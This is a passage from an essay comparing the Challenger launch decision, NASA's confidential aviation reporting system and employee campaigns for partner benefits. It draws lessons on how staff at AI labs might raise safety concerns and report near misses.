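4. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision without the engineers. Kilminster returned to the call and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.
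5. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, went on arguing for a delay. Mulloy and his manager phoned the head of the shuttle programme late that night about the weather at sea, but did not mention the seals.

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

Lund and Boisjoly both said the burden of proof was reversed that night. Thiokol normally had to show that its rockets were ready to fly, but its engineers felt they now had to prove that the seals would fail, and they had too little data to do so. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved.

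Mulloy denied telling Thiokol to reconsider, and Hardy said that anyone on the call had been free to speak. But the Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. It also found that Mulloy had waived a formal launch restriction, imposed because of seal damage, for six flights in a row without the top managers knowing. Diane Vaughan's work on normalised deviance suggests that the engineers were arguing against years of accepted risk as well as the pressure that night.

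NASA's launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit, and that he expected such a limit to be in the official launch criteria. If Thiokol and NASA had included the limit in those criteria months earlier, nobody would have needed to win an argument late at night. Neel Nanda values the thresholds in AI safety frameworks for a similar reason.

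### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after making the same mistake. They reported it to United, which warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences, so the FAA arranged for NASA to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976. The FAA pays for it, and NASA removes identifying details from the reports and passes on the lessons. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent in more than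 two million reports.

Federal rules guarantee the protection, so it doesn't depend on an employer's goodwill. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Someone who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, even if the FAA learns of the mistake another way.

This makes reporting routine, but it works best for unintended mistakes. It doesn't give engineers power over a manager who has decided to accept a risk. Commercial pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around a new system in its 737 MAX, according to Kroll and colleagues. The company told regulators that the system had already worked well in a military tanker, but didn't tell pilots about important differences, and fatal crashes followed. NASA had been running the aviation reporting system for a decade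 when it lost *Challenger*, and set up a similar one for its own programmes only afterwards.

An AI version could let staff at any lab report a near miss to an independent body, which would remove names and trade secrets and warn the other labs. The anonymous channels that California now requires are internal to each company, so a lab could learn from its own mistakes, as United did, while its competitors repeated them.

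### Conditions for success

Seven conditions might explain why some of these efforts worked.

| Condition | Partner benefits | Atomic scientists | *Challenger* engineers | Aviation reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | Partly; employers competed for staff | Yes, but the bomb was nearly ready | Yes, but managers held the veto | Yes; crews knew things nobody else did |
| Many participants | Varied widely | About 140 signers in a project of more than 100,000 people | A small team, almost united | Yes, once people trusted it |
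| Specific, affordable request | Yes | Specific, but leaders thought it could cost lives | Specific, but it threatened the schedule | Yes |
| Allies in leadership | Often | Few, and Compton argued against the report | Lund, until he changed his mind | Yes, at the FAA and NASA |
| Outside pressure | Yes, for and against | None, because of secrecy | None for delay | Yes, after a fatal crash |
| Time before the decision | Years | Weeks, after advisers had chosen | Hours | No single deadline |
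| Protection | Some, through confidential membership | Little | Little | Yes, in federal rules |

Scarce skills did not help much on their own. Few people could have replaced the Chicago scientists, but by July 1945 the government no longer needed their work to use the first bombs. NASA did need Thiokol's approval, and Hardy had said he would respect a refusal, but four managers controlled that approval, not the engineers. The bargaining power Roy Bahat describes therefore also depends on whether the employer still needs the employees' future work and whether the skilled employees themselves control something the employer needs. A researcher who objects after a model has finished training has lost much of that leverage.

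The number of employees involved seems to matter less than the use of petitions suggests. Boisjoly said that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching *Challenger*, but this near-unanimity among the experts didn't stop the launch. Gay employee groups ranged from a few people to about 2,000, according to EBSCO, and two people began the effort at Ford. A large group can make it harder to punish individuals or to dismiss a complaint as eccentric, but the *Challenger* engineers needed someone with authority to hold to their recommendation.

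All four efforts made specific requests, so being specific can't explain why two succeeded. How much the decision-makers expected to lose by agreeing explains the difference better. Insurance for partners and a reporting office cost little, but Stimson's advisers believed that holding back the bomb could lead to more American deaths, and Mulloy feared months of delay. Employees can sometimes change these expectations, as the benefits campaigners did by pointing to companies that already insured partners and had found it inexpensive.

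Allies in leadership can draw people into a campaign even before those allies have won anything. *CEO Ideology as an Element of the Corporate Opportunity Structure for Social Activists* (Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick, 2014) argues that employees use a chief executive's politics to judge whether activism is worth the risk. But an ally who gives way can do great damage. When Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, changed his mind about launching Challenger, the company replaced its recommendation against launching with written approval, and NASA managers could then tell their superiors that Thiokol had agreed.

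Outside pressure usually takes time to build, because outsiders must first learn of the dispute. The Chicago scientists could not legally tell the public, and the *Challenger* engineers had one evening to make their case. The benefits campaigners could keep trying after several years of defeats, with new allies and more examples from other firms. Staff at an AI company who want to affect a release would do better to start while the company is planning its tests than after it has announced a release date.

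Protection matters most for making reporting routine. The first people to speak up at Ford had little protection, and McDonald and Boisjoly had no special guarantee of it. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he testified to the Commission and reinstated him only after members of Congress objected. A few people will accept that risk, but people who expected to lose their licences would hardly have filed two million reports.

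Four cases are too few to show which condition is essential. They suggest that having several at once helps, and that being right does little to make up for a decision-maker who won't listen or a lack of time.

### How far the comparison goes

The successful campaign for same-sex partner benefits asked companies to give up far less than a campaign to slow AI development would. A company that insured same-sex partners paid slightly more for benefits and became more attractive to some recruits. An AI company that stopped training more powerful models could lose its customers, its best researchers and its place among the leading labs. The benefits campaign is therefore a better guide to how AI companies might respond to requests for a reporting channel, an extra test or access for an outside evaluator than to requests for a pause.

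Companies may also be less likely to copy an AI lab that slows down than one that offers partner benefits. Each company that offered those benefits put a little more pressure on its rivals to do the same, because they recruited from the same pool of workers. If one AI lab slows down, however, its rivals may gain by speeding up. Staff would then need several companies to act together, as the three Detroit carmakers did. The carmakers could do that without giving up sales or facing the concerns about competition law that AI companies have.

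The benefits campaign also had clearer evidence. Employees could show exactly whom the old policy excluded and what a new one would cost. Safety staff often have to argue about a danger that no model has yet caused, so their position is closer to Boisjoly's when NASA asked him for numbers he didn't have. The two failures are also famous because of what followed. Engineers have presumably talked managers out of other launches, and managers have overruled other objections without an accident, but neither would have led to a presidential inquiry.
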